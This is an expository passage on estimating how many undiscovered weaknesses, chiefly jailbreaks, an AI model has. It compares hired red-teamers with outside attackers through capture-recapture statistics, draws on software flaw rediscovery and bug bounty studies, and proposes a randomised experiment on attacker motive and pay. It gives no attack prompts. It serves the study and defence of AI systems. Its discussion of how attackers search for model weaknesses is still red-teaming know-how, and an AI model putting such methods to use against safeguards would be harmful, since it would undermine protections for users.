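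Suppose hired testers find 40 weaknesses in a model and outsiders, working separately on the same version, find 30. Ten weaknesses are on both lists, so the testers found one third of the outsiders' 30. If those 30 are typical, the testers also found one third of all the model's weaknesses, which puts the total at 40 × 30 ÷ 10 = 120. The two groups together found 60, so another 60 would remain undiscovered.

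With only ten shared finds, the estimate is rough. Chapman's formula, a version of the method for small samples, gives about 115, with a 95% range of roughly 70 to 160.

The larger problem is that some weaknesses are much easier to find than others. If both groups find the easy ones, their lists will overlap a lot even when they have missed most of the hard ones, and the estimated total will be too low. Suppose the model has 20 easy weaknesses and 240 hard ones. The testers find 16 easy and 24 hard, and the outsiders find 10 easy and 20 hard. If luck alone determines which ones each group finds, they will share about eight easy weaknesses and two hard ones. The counts are again 40, 30 and 10, but the true total is 260 rather than 120, and the testers have found about 15% of the weaknesses instead of a third.

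Other mistakes make the estimate too high. Ecologists who identify animals from genetic samples sometimes misread a sample and record a "ghost" animal that they never find again. A developer could make a similar mistake by listing two descriptions of one jailbreak as separate weaknesses. If the developer failed to match five of the ten shared weaknesses in the example, the estimate would double to 240. This mistake is especially likely with jailbreaks because people can reasonably disagree about whether two prompts that use the same trick exploit the same weakness.

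The estimate is also too high if the two groups search different areas, for example because the developer told its testers to concentrate on weapons while the outsiders preferred fraud. And if the developer fixes everything its testers report before outsiders get access, the lists can't overlap, so the method works only if both groups attack the same unrepaired version.

Two groups with identical motives would still produce different lists of weaknesses, so a small overlap between hired testers and genuinely motivated outsiders does not by itself show that motive leads people to different weaknesses. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) reports on AI models that searched software for security flaws twice. Depending on the model, between 35% and 83% of the confirmed flaws found in either run were found in both. The overlap between testers and outsiders should therefore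 be compared with the overlap between two teams of hired testers. If two such teams share 25% of their finds, but testers share only 10% with equally skilled outsiders who worked just as long, the difference needs an explanation.

### How often people find the same software flaw

Ordinary software has much better records of overlap than AI models do, partly because governments want to know about it. An intelligence agency that keeps a flaw secret to spy on people risks somebody else finding and using it too. Two studies in 2017 tried to measure that risk.

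Ablon and Bogart, at the research organisation RAND, got access to a private group's collection of more than 200 exploits, pieces of code that take advantage of a flaw. The group had built them between 2002 and 2016 for flaws that had no public fix at the time. Ablon and Bogart checked how many of these flaws other people later found and made public.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted how often two separate parties had reported the same software flaw. It used records of 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and the OpenSSL encryption library.

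| Study | Flaws | Period | Found again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | Private collection | 90 days | 0.87% |
| | | One year | 5.76% |
| | | 14 years | 40% |
| Herr and colleagues | OpenSSL | Until a public fix | 3.5% |
| | Chrome | Until a public fix | 10.8% |
| | Firefox | Until a public fix | 14.0% |
| | Android | Until a public fix | 21.9% |
| | All four | Until a public fix | 12.7% |

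The rates differ partly because the studies compared different people. Ablon and Bogart measured how often the public found flaws that one private group already knew about. Herr and colleagues counted cases where any two parties found the same flaw, and those parties might have had similar skills and used the same tools. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private exploit developers look for different flaws than the public does, and that reading code by hand turns up different flaws than fuzzing, in which software feeds a program junk data until it crashes.

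Time also matters a great deal, as the rise from under 1% to 40% in the same collection shows. Herr and colleagues could count a second report only if it arrived before a fix became public, and few people report a flaw after that, so their figures are probably too low.

Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND's collection of exploits is small and may be unusual. (The VEP is the process by which the US government decides whether to disclose a flaw.) RAND's yearly figure of 5.76% also fits poorly with its finding that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before its flaw becomes public. At a constant rate, that average would mean about 13% of flaws become public each year. The 5.76% and the 6.9 years come from different parts of the data, and the 5.76% is a median of very uneven years, so it may be too low.

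In July 2017, *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) reported that 15% to 20% of flaws were found at least twice within a year. Herr and colleagues then learned that many of Chrome's "duplicates" were repeat reports from one person or from Google's own testing software, and they published lower rates in October. This is the matching problem again, but here it made the overlap look too large.

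Both studies also give reasons to doubt that people find flaws independently. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that when one flaw becomes known, other people search the same code, a practice one developer called "vulturing". Jailbreak hobbyists must do this even more, because they copy and alter one another's prompts.

There is also some evidence that people rediscover the most serious flaws less often. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, told Herr and colleagues that people had rediscovered 16.9% of flaws in its most severe category, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two. If jailbreaks follow the same pattern, a capture-recapture estimate would be too low mainly because it missed the most serious weaknesses.

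None of this shows that motive caused the difference between the two studies, because the private group differed from the public one in skill and methods as well as purpose. Ablon and Bogart note that a small overlap could mean that flaws are plentiful, in which case even two similar groups would rarely find the same ones.

The closest thing to a test with state hackers covers only five serious flaws, from the hacking tools that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked from the US National Security Agency. One of the five had already turned up in other attacks. Herr and colleagues rightly warn against making much of that 20%, because nobody outside the agency knows how many other flaws it had.

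### Studies that come close

No published experiment seems to have compared assigned and motivated attackers on an AI system with everything else equal, but a few studies have changed one factor at a time.

Feffer and colleagues came closest to this comparison on AI systems by testing different instructions, but they used AI attackers and didn't vary incentives. They found that instructions for AI attackers usually begin by assigning a role, while instructions for people usually begin with an objective and often include rules about what not to do. They list the effect of role-play on attacks as untested.

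There is a better test of the effect of payment. In July 2024 Google raised the top reward in its main bug bounty from $31,337 to $101,010 but left the rewards in some of its other programmes unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after. Reports of exceptional quality rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, and reports of flaws in the most sensitive products also became more common. The other programmes had no significant increase.

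The number of newcomers stayed about the same, but a few were unusually productive, and people already in the programme shifted towards more valuable flaws. Money therefore seems to affect both what people look for and who takes part. Wang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the productive newcomers were more skilled than earlier ones or just tried harder for the larger reward. A direct test would have to separate skill from effort, since a developer can get more skill by hiring differently but may not get more effort that way.

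The best model for such a test comes from outside security. *The Confederacy of Heterogeneous Software Organizations and Heterogeneous Developers* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2012) reports an experiment in which more than 1,000 programmers spent up to ten days on a real problem for NASA, choosing what to pack in a spacecraft's medical kit. Some competed alone and others worked in teams of five.

The researchers ranked the programmers by skill, paired neighbours in the ranking and randomly picked one of each pair to choose how to work. The other got the same arrangement without being asked. The researchers also randomly selected some of the programmers to compete for cash prizes.

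| Arrangement | Hours worked by people who chose it | Hours worked by people assigned to it |
|---|---|---|
| Competing alone | 14.92 | 6.60 |
| Working in a team | 11.57 | 8.97 |

People who chose to compete alone worked more than twice as long as equally skilled people assigned to do so. The match between the person and the arrangement seems to matter. If competitive people simply worked harder at everything, those who preferred teams would have worked less than average, but they worked more.

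This is good evidence that choice can make equally skilled people more persistent, and persistence is the most plausible advantage of motivated attackers. But these programmers had all volunteered for a programming contest, and they could choose how to work but not what to work on. They were also building something rather than trying to break it.

### A direct test

Researchers could adapt this design to AI systems. They might recruit 160 people, including professional testers and hobbyists, and give everyone a day of practice attacks to measure their skill. Each person would then get the same access to a sealed copy of one model, which nobody would patch during the experiment.

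The researchers would randomly assign participants in three ways. Half would play a particular attacker, such as a fraudster, and the rest would simply look for failures. Half would get a flat wage, and the rest would get a smaller wage plus a reward for each new weakness they found. Half would choose their own goals, and the rest would get goals from somebody else. These combinations make eight groups of 20, but each comparison can use all 160 people. To measure the effect of payment, for example, the researchers would compare the 80 people on a flat wage with the 80 on rewards.

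People who choose their own goals might pick easier targets, which would skew a comparison with people who are assigned goals. The researchers could pair participants by skill, let one person in each pair choose a goal, and assign the same goal to the other, so that both attack the same target but only one wanted to. In a separate comparison, the developer could pick the goals for some participants, to test whether outsiders choose better targets.

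All participants would first work for the same fixed time, say 40 hours, to show whether any of the three changes makes an hour of work more productive. They could then stop or continue for up to a month on the same payment terms. This second stage would measure persistence and whether the extra hours led to more finds. Judges who didn't know which group an attack came from would decide which finds were distinct and how serious they were.

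An experiment of this size could detect a moderate effect if the model had enough weaknesses. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% advantage in finds per hour, the researchers would need about 630 finds, or four per person. They would need more in practice because a few people usually make most of the finds, and one exceptional hobbyist could change the result. Pairing people by skill only partly solves this, because a day of practice won't identify everyone who turns out to be exceptional after three weeks.

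### Motives that researchers can't assign

A randomised experiment can vary pay, roles and freedom of choice, but it can't make a randomly chosen person want to poison someone. No ethics board would let researchers find people who already want to and give them a capable model to practise on. Participants also couldn't use stolen accounts or attack a developer's suppliers, as some real criminals have.

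Selection is nearly as much of a problem. Criminals have good reasons not to sign up for a study that records everything they type, and those who did would probably be unusually careless or no longer active. Even harmless hobbyists might lose interest if they had to sign a consent form and follow a timetable, because part of the appeal of jailbreaking is that nobody asked them to do it.

For criminals, the best available substitute is probably the developers' own records. A company could take the weaknesses its testers found before release, leave out those it had fixed, and check how many of the rest later appeared in real misuse. This method would have the usual faults of capture-recapture, and it would cover only the attackers the company caught. But the company already has both sets of records, and comparing them wouldn't give anyone a new way to do harm.
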